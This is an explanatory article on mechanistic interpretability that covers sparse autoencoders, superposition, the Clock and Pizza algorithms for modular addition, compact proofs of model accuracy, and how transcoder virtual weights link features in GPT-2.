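# How the features of a neural network combine into an algorithm

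## Features, circuits and the missing account of how they work together

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations on lists of numbers. Engineers choose the general layout (the architecture), and an automatic training process adjusts the network's parameters, also called weights, until the outputs fit a large body of examples. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters. These numbers determine what the model does, but reading through them doesn't reveal how it does it.

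In an informal 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah compared a researcher studying a neural network to someone who has a compiled program but not its source code. The parameters correspond to the binary file, the architecture to the machine that runs it, and the activations (the numbers the network computes for a given input) to the program's memory. The comparison also gives a reason to study the parameters. A language model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to learn its behaviour by trying them, but the parameters are a finite description of its behaviour on every input, if someone can decipher them. Olah expected this to be at least as hard as deciphering a large, complicated compiled program.

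### The forward pass of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces, at each position, a probability for every possible next token. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. Interpretability researchers commonly use a description of the forward pass that comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

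Each token starts as a vector, its embedding. This vector is the first state of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. The layers come in blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Leaving out a rescaling step that most models apply before each layer, one block does this:

$$x' = x + \text{Attn}(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \text{MLP}(x')$$

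After the last block, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into one score per possible next token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. An attention layer consists of several heads. Each head compares a vector computed at the current position (the query) with vectors computed at the current position and each earlier one (the keys). It converts the match scores into weights that sum to one, then uses them to add a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current residual stream.

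The MLP works on one position at a time. In its simplest form it is

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry separately, for instance ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The entries that come out of $\sigma$ are the layer's neurons.

Since every layer only adds to the residual stream, the input to any later layer is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. This makes it easy to trace each part of the input to its source. The nonlinear steps, mainly $\sigma$ and the softmax inside attention, are harder to analyze because the response to a sum of two contributions generally differs from the sum of the responses to each.

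### Features and superposition

Reverse engineers make sense of a program's memory by dividing it into variables. The counterpart of a variable in a neural network is a feature, which is a property of the input or of the ongoing computation that the network represents. Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in the space of activations. If "this text is in Korean" is a feature, then the component of the activation vector along its direction measures how strongly the feature is active.

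Researchers have not settled on a stricter definition. Olah found it unsatisfactory to define a feature as a property that a human can name, since a network may have features that people do not understand. He was also dissatisfied with counting any function of the input as a feature, since "car or cat" would then qualify as much as "car". He preferred to define features as the independent units into which a representation decomposes, though he admitted that this was fuzzy. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) also calls the notion "central yet elusive".

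Neurons are the obvious candidates for features, and some have a clear meaning, but many do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to unrelated kinds of input like these.

One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. For example, a two-dimensional plane can store three features as unit vectors 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, then measuring the stored vector along the three directions gives $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. A ReLU removes the two negative readings and recovers the feature exactly. If the first two features are both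 active at strength 1, the readings are $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ and $-1$, so the ReLU recovers both features at half strength. The scheme works well when features are sparse, meaning that each is active on few inputs and any two are seldom active together. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions, so features interfere less.

Bricken and colleagues tried to train networks without superposition by forcing very few neurons to be active at once, but found that neurons could stay polysemantic anyway. To explain why, they consider a network with a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires for two of them, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$, so ordinary training favours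 the polysemantic neuron. They concluded that it was better to leave the network as it is and look for the features afterwards.

### Sparse autoencoders

The usual tool for that search is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Given an activation vector $x$ with $d$ entries, the SAE computes a longer vector $z$ with $m$ entries, and from $z$ an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

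$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space, and the corresponding entry of $z$ is the amount of that direction present in $x$. In other words, $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary. Each unit of the SAE, with its direction, is a dictionary feature. Training minimises

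$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term, the sum of the absolute values in $z$, is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. Increasing $\lambda$ leaves fewer active features, which are easier to interpret, but makes the copy of $x$ less accurate (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*). In practice, some error always remains, so the dictionary accounts for only part of what is in the activations.

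Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a transformer with one block and 512 MLP neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they studied one with 4,096 most closely. Many of its features each responded to a single recognisable thing. The team left open whether a network is in some fundamental sense made of such features or whether they are a convenient description after the fact.

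To find out what a dictionary feature stands for, researchers commonly collect the texts on which it is most active. They may also multiply its direction by the unembedding matrix to see which output tokens it promotes. Shu and colleagues illustrate both methods with a feature that is active on a passage about starch and cooking pits and that raises the scores of "food", "Foods" and "consumer". Neither method shows what later layers do with the feature.

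The training objective also doesn't measure how later layers use a feature, since the formula above contains $x$ and $\hat{x}$ but nothing from those layers. Bricken and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a feature's downstream effects, which the SAE's training doesn't use, can then serve as an independent check on the feature. But an SAE can also reach a low loss without capturing anything about the computation that follows.

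### Inventory, connections, procedure

If the SAE worked well and every dictionary feature has a correct label, the researcher has an inventory of what the network represents, but still needs to find out which features affect which others. Researchers do this by ablation (removing a feature's contribution and watching what changes) or by calculation from the weights, often after replacing an MLP layer with a transcoder, a sparse network trained to imitate the layer. For a single prompt, they can draw the result as an attribution graph, with active features as nodes and estimated influences as edges. A set of units and connections that carries out a particular behaviour is called a circuit.

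Knowing the connections is not enough to know what procedure the features carry out together: which operation combines them, in what order and under which conditions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* sets the goal of specifying the network's computation completely, possibly as explicitly as pseudocode. Olah used his analogy to call for the same thing. He wrote that a line of code such as `y = x + 5` is meaningless to someone who does not know what `x` and `y` are, but that what they are ultimately depends on how the rest of the program uses them.

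An online shop's delivery charge shows how much programs with the same variables can differ. The variables are whether the basket is large (over £50, say), whether the customer is a member, and the delivery fee, which is either nothing or £5. Here are two programs that use exactly these three variables.

| Basket | Member | Fee if *either* condition earns free delivery | Fee if *both* are required |
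|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Yes | £0 | £0 |
| Large | No | £0 | £5 |
| Small | Yes | £0 | £5 |
| Small | No | £5 | £5 |

The inventories are identical, and so are the connections, since basket size and membership both affect the fee in each program. The average strength of each connection is also the same. Under either rule, switching membership on or off while holding the basket fixed changes the fee by £5 for half of the four customer types, an average influence of £2.50. Basket size has the same average influence under both rules. A diagram labelled with these averages would therefore be the same for both shops, even though their fees differ for half the customer types.

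Looking at one customer at a time distinguishes the programs. For a member with a large basket, changing only the membership or only the basket size leaves the fee the same under the "either" rule but adds £5 under the "both" rule. Someone still has to collect these results across customers and work out the rule behind them. This is quick with two yes-or-no variables. But nobody can go through all the combinations in a dictionary of a hundred thousand features, each with a range of possible values, so researchers need another way to find the rule.

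### How much of the procedure researchers have

Very little is known about how dictionary features work together. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) credit earlier work with uncovering substantial structure in the representations that networks use, but write that "little progress has been made" on how the weights and nonlinearities compute with those representations. They say this is partly because SAE-style methods and transcoders describe a network using simpler functions that differ in form from its own, which makes it hard to relate the description to the network's weights and nonlinearities.

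This group, whose core contributors all work at the interpretability company Goodfire, has an interest in the verdict because it offers a competing method, which splits the weights themselves into parameter components. But it applies the verdict to its own results too. Its attribution graphs, made for a language model with 67 million parameters, also have the delivery-fee problem. The group says they track how strongly one node influenced another but leave out the functional relationship between the two. Nobody could compute the model's output from such a graph without going back to the original model, so the group calls its own explanations of the model's behaviour incomplete.

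Researchers who favour dictionaries have not claimed otherwise. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues called decomposition into components "just the beginning of the work". Elhage and colleagues had already analysed a one-layer transformer with attention and no MLP. So much of that model is linear that they could describe it in terms of its inputs and outputs and skip the intermediate variables. This no longer works when the model has even a single MLP layer with ReLU, and Bricken and colleagues called that model "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand".

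The plan at the time was to study features first, then the larger structures they form. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) hoped that these structures would appear once researchers had a firm base of features and circuits, as they had in image-recognition networks. Researchers had found families of features in those networks that differ only in, say, orientation, with the weights between them organised in the same way. Olah wrote that superposition had made such structure much harder to find in language models.

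Work from 2026 suggests that better dictionaries alone have not explained how features work together. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) asks whether the known effects of individual features add up to their joint effect. It observes that existing evaluations of SAEs measure reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability, none of which shows when separately studied features will combine into a faithful joint explanation. *PolySAE* (2026) criticizes the standard SAE decoder because it can only add features together and has no term for interactions between them. A decoder with interaction terms would still only describe how an activation vector is put together, not what the next layer does with it. A post from the research group Apollo Research, *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, attributes the problem to studying activations, as most interpretability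 work does, when the weights contain the network's functional structure.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025) treats validating a description as a separate step of reverse engineering. It also cautions that probes (simple classifiers trained to detect a concept in the activations) detect correlations rather than causal variables. A concept can be readable from the activations even if the network does not use it.

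Some purposes do not require knowing the procedure. A researcher who wants an alarm when a certain feature becomes active needs little more than a reliable feature. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, not knowing the procedure makes it harder to edit a model's parameters with precise, predictable effects, and to predict how the model will behave on data unlike the data on which researchers studied it. The shop example shows both problems. If an engineer disables the membership variable, the program treats every customer as a non-member. Under the "either" rule, members with small baskets start paying for delivery and other customers are unaffected. Under the "both" rule, nobody gets free delivery. An engineer who had seen only members with large baskets and non-members with small ones could not predict which of these would happen.

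The stakes are higher for claims about safety. Olah gave "a model will never lie" as an example of a claim one would like to establish, which would have to hold for inputs that nobody has tested, including the worst ones. He thought one might be able to argue for it by enumerating over a complete set of features, but called the idea vague and highly speculative.

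## What a full algorithmic account looks like: addition on a clock face

For a few very small networks, researchers do know most of the procedure. The best-studied of these do modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because the count starts again at twelve. In general, $(a+b) \bmod n$ is the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $n$.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to compute $(a+b) \bmod 113$ and worked out from the weights how they do it. The network they studied most closely has one block with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It receives three tokens ($a$, $b$ and an equals sign) and outputs a score, or logit, for each of the 113 possible answers $c$. The team trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions and tested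 it on the rest. It soon answered the training questions perfectly but did badly on the test questions for about 10,000 passes through the training data, after which its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The team wanted to explain this delayed jump, which researchers call grokking.

### The procedure

The network places the numbers 0 to 112 on a circle. Adding 1 moves a number $k/113$ of the way round, where the whole number $k$ is the circle's frequency. The number $a$ therefore sits at $(\cos w_k a, \sin w_k a)$, with $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The network uses five such circles side by side, with $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and does the following on each:

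1. The embedding matrix turns $a$ and $b$ into $\cos w_k a$, $\sin w_k a$, $\cos w_k b$ and $\sin w_k b$.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the position of the sum. If $a$ sits at $(x_a, y_a)$ and $b$ at $(x_b, y_b)$, the trigonometric identities for adding angles put $a+b$ at $(x_a x_b - y_a y_b,\ y_a x_b + x_a y_b)$.
3. The weights that lead from the neurons to the logits compare this position with that of each candidate answer: $\cos w_k(a+b-c) = \cos w_k(a+b)\cos w_k c + \sin w_k(a+b)\sin w_k c$.
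4. The same weights add up the results from the five circles to give the logit for $c$.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero, so the right answer gets the top score on every circle.

Take 100 + 30 = 130, which leaves a remainder of 17. On the circle with $k=14$, the number 100 sits at 140.2° and 30 sits at 258.1°. Their coordinates are (−0.77, 0.64) and (−0.21, −0.98). The identities in step 2 give

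$$\cos: (-0.77)(-0.21) - (0.64)(-0.98) \approx 0.79, \qquad \sin: (0.64)(-0.21) + (-0.77)(-0.98) \approx 0.62$$

The point (0.79, 0.62) is at 38.2°, the angle for 17. Here are the scores for 17 and two wrong answers, with all five circles weighted equally.

| Frequency $k$ | Score of 17 | Score of 18 | Score of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
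| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Sum | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

On the circle with $k=14$, 25 is almost indistinguishable from 17 (0.998 against 1), because eight steps of 14/113 of a turn come to just short of a full turn. On the other circles, 25 is farther from 17, and together these circles rule it out.

### The evidence for it

The Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, so it can show which frequencies the weights contain. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six are noticeably present in the embedding matrix, and later layers make substantial use of five. The matrix from neurons to logits consists almost entirely of sines and cosines at those five frequencies, with a remainder of less than 0.55% of its size. These ten waves correspond to ten directions in the space of neuron activations. If the account is right, the activation along each direction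 should be proportional to $\cos w_k(a+b)$ or $\sin w_k(a+b)$. That formula explains between 93% and 98% of the variance, depending on the direction.

Wavy weights might still be a by-product of something else, so Nanda and colleagues also tested what happened when they removed parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. When they removed the ten directions from the neuron activations, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of about 4.73 from random guessing.

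The team also studied how the circuit formed during training by looking for the finished network's five frequencies in earlier versions. From about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, performance on the training questions depended increasingly on these frequencies, although test loss hardly moved. The circuit was therefore mostly in place before test accuracy jumped, which happened while the network was losing what it had memorised. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still names grokking as the controlled setting in which researchers have demonstrated such progress measures most completely. However, the measures rely on frequencies read from the finished network, and the team could not predict when the jump would come.

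### Another route to the same answers

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this procedure the Clock and found that a very similar network can perform modular addition without it. They used a modulus of 59 and compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights are constant. Constant attention can add the embeddings of $a$ and $b$ but cannot multiply them.

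The procedure they found in the constant-attention network, which they called the Pizza, starts from the same circles but takes the midpoint between $a$ and $b$:

$$\tfrac12(E_a + E_b) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

Here $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the positions of the two numbers. For 100 and 30 on the circle used above, the midpoint lies at 199.1°, about half-way between the centre and the rim. Doubling the angle gives 398.2°, or 38.2° after a full turn, which is again the position of 17. The MLP can do the doubling with absolute values, since $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$ and a pair of ReLUs makes an absolute value. The resulting score is

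$$\left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor at the front is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero when $a$ and $b$ are directly opposite each other. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. A network needs several circles to tell such sums apart. The constant-attention network answered 32.8% of questions correctly when Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles, and 91.4% when they kept three. The standard transformer answered every question correctly with three.

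Unlike the two delivery-fee programs, the two complete networks give the same answer to every question, so we cannot tell them apart by their answers. Zhong and colleagues therefore compared how the logits respond to small changes in the embeddings. Averaging treats $a$ and $b$ alike, and the responses to changes in $a$ and in $b$ had a similarity of 99.37% in the constant-attention network, against 33.36% in the standard one. They also fitted the Pizza and Clock formulas to the logits that the constant-attention network produced from one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%.

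They then built networks with attention part-way between constant and standard, and found a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock as attention became more flexible. But these results cover only the networks whose embeddings form clean circles. About 34% of the one-layer transformers passed the test for circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. In others, the embeddings formed lines or three-dimensional curves, and nobody had worked out the procedure those networks used.

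Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. They grouped neurons by frequency and examined each group's values before the ReLU for every pair of inputs. These values would trace a circle if attention had already computed the position of the sum, and fill a disc if it had only averaged the inputs. The values formed a disc in both kinds of network, including trained examples of each that Zhong and colleagues had published, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance. They concluded that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, "does not occur naturally in practice".

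This result is consistent with most of the 2023 account, because Nanda and colleagues had said only that the attention and MLP layers together form the products. It challenges the claim that attention does the multiplying. The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured at the output remain, but the case for treating them as two separate algorithms is weaker. The theory behind the result assumes that each neuron's input is a sum of one wave in $a$ and one in $b$, an assumption the group supports with tests on hundreds of networks.

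An earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025), describes the procedure more abstractly and compares it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a few remainders are enough to identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In this account, each frequency likewise narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, as $k=14$ does with 17 and 25 in the table above, and the network picks the candidate that fits all the frequencies. The theory implies that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The frequency counts in the paper's trained networks fit this well, whether the networks were thought to use the Clock, the Pizza or a plain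 MLP.

So two networks can run the same algorithm at one level of description and different ones at a lower level, much as two programs can both search a list in order but store it differently. The lower level matters for some purposes, such as predicting which questions a damaged network will get wrong, because a Pizza with circles missing fails on opposite pairs and a Clock does not.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

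Ablation usually measures the average effect of removing what an explanation leaves out. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set a stricter test by using the explanation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. If the explanation captures how the network works, the proof can establish a bound close to the true accuracy without checking most inputs individually.

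They tried this on an easier task than modular addition, naming the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 transformers with one attention head and no MLP. The explanation is short. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. Given 12, 40, 7 and 38, the head puts about 92% of its attention on 40 and nearly all the rest on 38.

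A proof here consists of a calculation on the network's weights and a mathematical argument that the result cannot exceed the true accuracy. The team measures a proof's length by how much arithmetic the calculation takes. The figures below are averages over the 151 networks, whose true accuracy is 99.92%.

| Proof | What it uses | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing: it runs all 16.8 million inputs | about $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
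| Cubic | Attention output is a weighted average, so inputs with at most three different numbers settle the rest | about $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | In addition, attention depends on a number's size, so all sufficiently small numbers can share one worst case | about $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The brute-force proof gives the model's exact accuracy without explaining how the model works. The cubic proof needs about four million times less arithmetic, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Shortening the proof further requires the whole explanation and makes the guarantee much weaker. Knowledge of the mechanism also strengthens the guarantee for a proof of a given length. The sub-cubic proof uses the fact that some terms hardly change from one input to another. Without this step, the guaranteed accuracy drops from 70.2% to 34.9% with about the same amount of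 computation.

The proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation does not cover. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation. It sets the unexplained parts to whatever values would most hurt the network's performance, rather than to zero or their average. A loose bound can therefore mean that the explanation has left out something real. Consistent with this, the bounds were tighter for networks whose attention weights were closer to the simple pattern in which larger numbers get more attention, even for proofs of the same length.

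But a bound can also be loose because it allows for small errors all lining up, when in fact they don't. The team ran into this when they simplified three matrices that the network multiplies together. Each simplification was nearly exact, but the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up, which would be a serious obstacle in networks with many layers. A loose bound therefore doesn't show that an explanation is wrong, though a tight bound that takes little computation to verify is strong evidence for it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation for both accuracy and simplicity. The section "Testing whether a recovered graph is the network's algorithm" covers other formal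 tests.

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied this standard to the earlier work on modular addition and found that it did not explain how the MLP's several hundred ReLUs turn its inputs into its outputs. Earlier researchers had established what those inputs and outputs are, but only by running the MLP on every possible input.

Their answer, for networks with constant attention, is that the neurons carry out numerical integration, the schoolbook method of estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles. Each neuron has a preferred angle $\phi$. It responds most strongly when the midpoint of $a$ and $b$ lies in a matching direction, and it affects the logits with an angle of $2\phi$. The preferred angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so the sum over neurons approximates

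$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2} + \phi\right)\right]\cos(wc + 2\phi)\,d\phi \;=\; \tfrac23 \cos w(a+b-c)$$

and each neuron supplies one rectangle. In the network they studied most, this sum differs from the exact integral by 3% to 5%. The error they could *prove* without trying every input was between 48% and 70%. That is better than nothing, since a bound of 100% or more would be empty, but it shows how much of the rectangles' good behaviour the explanation leaves open.

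Overall, the logits of this supposed Pizza network also turned out to fit the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula, with $R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.86. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. It adds to the correct answer's score when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite, which is where the Pizza algorithm is weakest. Simple formulas had fitted the network well for over a year before anyone accounted for this wave's contribution.

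### What an account has to contain

These studies suggest five requirements for an algorithmic account, meaning a description that would let someone else work through the computation and check it.

1. It names the variables and says how to measure them. For modular addition, these are sines and cosines at listed frequencies, which anyone can calculate from $a$ and $b$ and compare with the activations.
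2. It gives the operation on each link. "The MLP forms the products" reports a result. The integral above says how a layer that contains no multiplication of one input by another can produce it.
3. It states the inputs it covers. All 12,769 pairs fall within the account of the 2023 network. A wider claim fared worse, according to McCracken and colleagues: Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a generalised version of the algorithm also explains networks that combine reorderings of a list, but Stander and colleagues studied such networks under the same conditions and found a different kind of circuit.
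4. It accounts for what is left over. Single-frequency formulas describe 433 of the 512 neurons in the 2023 network well, and 79 less well. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the 433 with their formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. But they left the other 79 as they were, so this test says little about what those neurons do.
5. It makes predictions that could fail. The Pizza formula implies that a network reduced to one circle should fail for particular differences between $a$ and $b$. Zhong and colleagues found that accuracy dropped to zero at such differences in the constant-attention network and did not depend on the difference in the standard one.

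### Why the method did not carry over

The researchers had two advantages that nobody has with a language model. They knew the task exactly, so they could write down the correct output for any input and ask what calculation would produce it. No formula gives the correct continuation of a piece of text. The network was also small enough to test on every possible input. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has more than $10^{18}$ possible inputs of just four tokens. Even so, Nanda and colleagues reported that the analysis took a lot of manual effort, and thought that larger models would require automated methods.

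The team's greatest advantage was being able to guess the variables. Sines and cosines are a natural way to describe anything that goes round in a circle, and when the team looked at the weights in those terms, a few frequencies stood out. For modular multiplication, the same guess was wrong. Earlier researchers examined networks trained on it using the ordinary frequencies and reported that the networks used all of them, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) instead uses waves suited to multiplication. Modulo a prime, every number except zero is a power of some fixed number, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which leaves remainder 5. A wave that looks irregular when plotted against the numbers themselves can be regular when plotted against the exponents, so someone who didn't know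 this number theory could examine the right weights and miss the pattern.

Other recent work has mostly stayed within modular arithmetic. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) follows two-layer networks through training and describes how one frequency comes to dominate each neuron, depending on the random starting weights. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating model uses the same trigonometric identities to add numbers shown as pictures. Researchers have also recovered parts of the arithmetic in general language models (see "Procedures recovered in language models: addition, counting and rhyme").

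A sparse autoencoder is meant to replace the guessing, but it might not have found these variables. Its sparsity penalty favours features that are zero on most inputs, and when the modulus is 113, $\cos w_k a$ is never exactly zero for any whole number $a$. Even a dictionary of the right variables would have left the MLP unexplained. More generally, Yip and colleagues say that researchers can compress activations into features, but that compressing the nonlinear step from one set of features to the next remains an open problem.

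## How one feature influences another through the weights

Suppose a team trains one sparse autoencoder on the vectors entering an MLP layer of a language model and another on the vectors leaving it. For any text, the team can list the features active before and after the layer, but these lists don't show which earlier features produced which later ones.

We can measure one feature's influence on a later one by changing the earlier feature slightly and seeing how much the later one changes, but the result depends on what else is active. For example, suppose a neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(p + q - 1)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the activations of two features. If $q = 0$ and $p = 0.5$, a small increase in $p$ has no effect, because the neuron's output stays at zero. If $q = 1$, the output rises by the same amount as $p$. A dictionary feature typically involves many neurons, each with its own condition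 for responding to a change.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a "Polish surname" feature before the MLP. An experiment on one input might show that this feature is important for activating some feature after the MLP. It wouldn't show whether an English surname would have activated the later feature just as well, or whether the Polish surname feature is sometimes active without the later one. Averaging over many inputs gives one number per pair of features, but that number no longer describes any particular input.

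### Transcoders and virtual weights

Dunefsky and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the MLP with a transcoder. A transcoder computes its activations $z$ and output $\text{TC}(x)$ with the same formulas as a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to reproduce the MLP's output instead of its own input $x$, by minimising $\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$.

Each transcoder feature has two vectors. The encoder vector (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$) determines how strongly the feature responds to the residual stream. The decoder vector (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) is what the feature adds to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. Since layers only add to the residual stream, a source feature $s$ in one layer contributes

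$$z_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

to the input of a target feature $t$ in a later layer, where $d_s$ is the source's decoder vector and $e_t$ the target's encoder vector. (This leaves out the rescaling step before each layer.) The dot product $d_s \cdot e_t$ is the virtual weight. It depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same for every text, and only the activation $z_s$ changes.

Suppose a target feature for semicolons inside citations has three source features at the same token position. Its virtual weights are 0.9 from "semicolon", 0.7 from "in a citation" and −1.5 from "program code". When active, the first two sources have activation 2 and the third has activation 1, so they contribute 1.8, 1.4 and −1.5. The target's activation is the sum of these contributions minus a threshold, or zero if the sum is below the threshold. In a transcoder, the threshold comes from the bias $b_{\text{enc}}$.

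| Active sources | Total input | Activation if the threshold is 2 | Activation if the threshold is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semicolon | 1.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Citation | 1.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Semicolon and citation | 3.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| All three | 1.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

With a threshold of 2, the target needs both a semicolon and a citation, and program code switches it off. With a threshold of 1, either a semicolon or a citation is enough. The virtual weights are the same in both columns, so we can't tell from them alone whether the target needs one of these or both, just as we couldn't from the averages for the delivery charge. But the threshold is also a fixed number that anyone can look up, and for a target with three sources, the weights and threshold together give the complete rule.

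The example also shows why a contribution differs from the effect of an ablation. In the third row, the semicolon supplies 1.8 of the 3.2 units of input. If the threshold is 2, removing either the semicolon or the citation feature reduces the target's activation from 1.2 to zero, even though each supplies only part of the input.

Virtual weights cover only the direct route through the residual stream. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) lists two other routes. Attention heads can carry a source feature's output to another position, and features in the layers between the source and target can pass the influence on. The strength of a route through attention depends on the attention weights, which change from prompt to prompt. The paper uses cross-layer transcoders, so its virtual weights use the sum of the source's decoder vectors for all the layers it writes to before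 the target (see "Tracing a computation on a single prompt").

### What transcoders show about GPT-2

Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much they could learn from these connections by trying to identify features without seeing any text. One feature was in the ninth of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. They had the index numbers of prompts on which it was strongly active and could compute activations and weights, but they could not read the prompts. To find out what an early feature responds to, they multiplied its encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary.

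At the position where the target feature was active, its strongest sources were features for semicolons. Through attention, it received input from features for years such as 1973 and 1967, for surnames and for an opening bracket. The researchers guessed that the target feature responds to semicolons in citations, then looked at the text. Its top examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

They also studied how GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. A handful of transcoder features in one layer recovered most of the model's performance, while a comparable result took many more neurons. These features respond to years in a certain range and raise the scores of the years that follow. Performance dropped sharply when the team included the 24th feature on their list, which raised the scores of all years about equally. Even without that feature, the transcoder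 performed worse than the original model.

In three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders preserved the model's predictions at least as well as sparse autoencoders with the same number of active features. The comparison may slightly favor transcoders, because both methods used a learning rate tuned on transcoders. More importantly, a virtual weight describes the transcoder, which may not compute its output in the same way as the MLP it replaces. The section "Testing whether a recovered graph is the network's algorithm" discusses this problem.

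### Keeping the MLP, or changing it

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, leave the MLP in place. They train two autoencoders together, one on each side of it, and push the training towards dictionaries in which each output feature depends on few input features. If $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the activations before and after the MLP, training minimises

$$\text{MSE}(x,\hat{x}) + \text{MSE}(y,\hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial s_{y,i}}{\partial s_{x,j}}\right|$$

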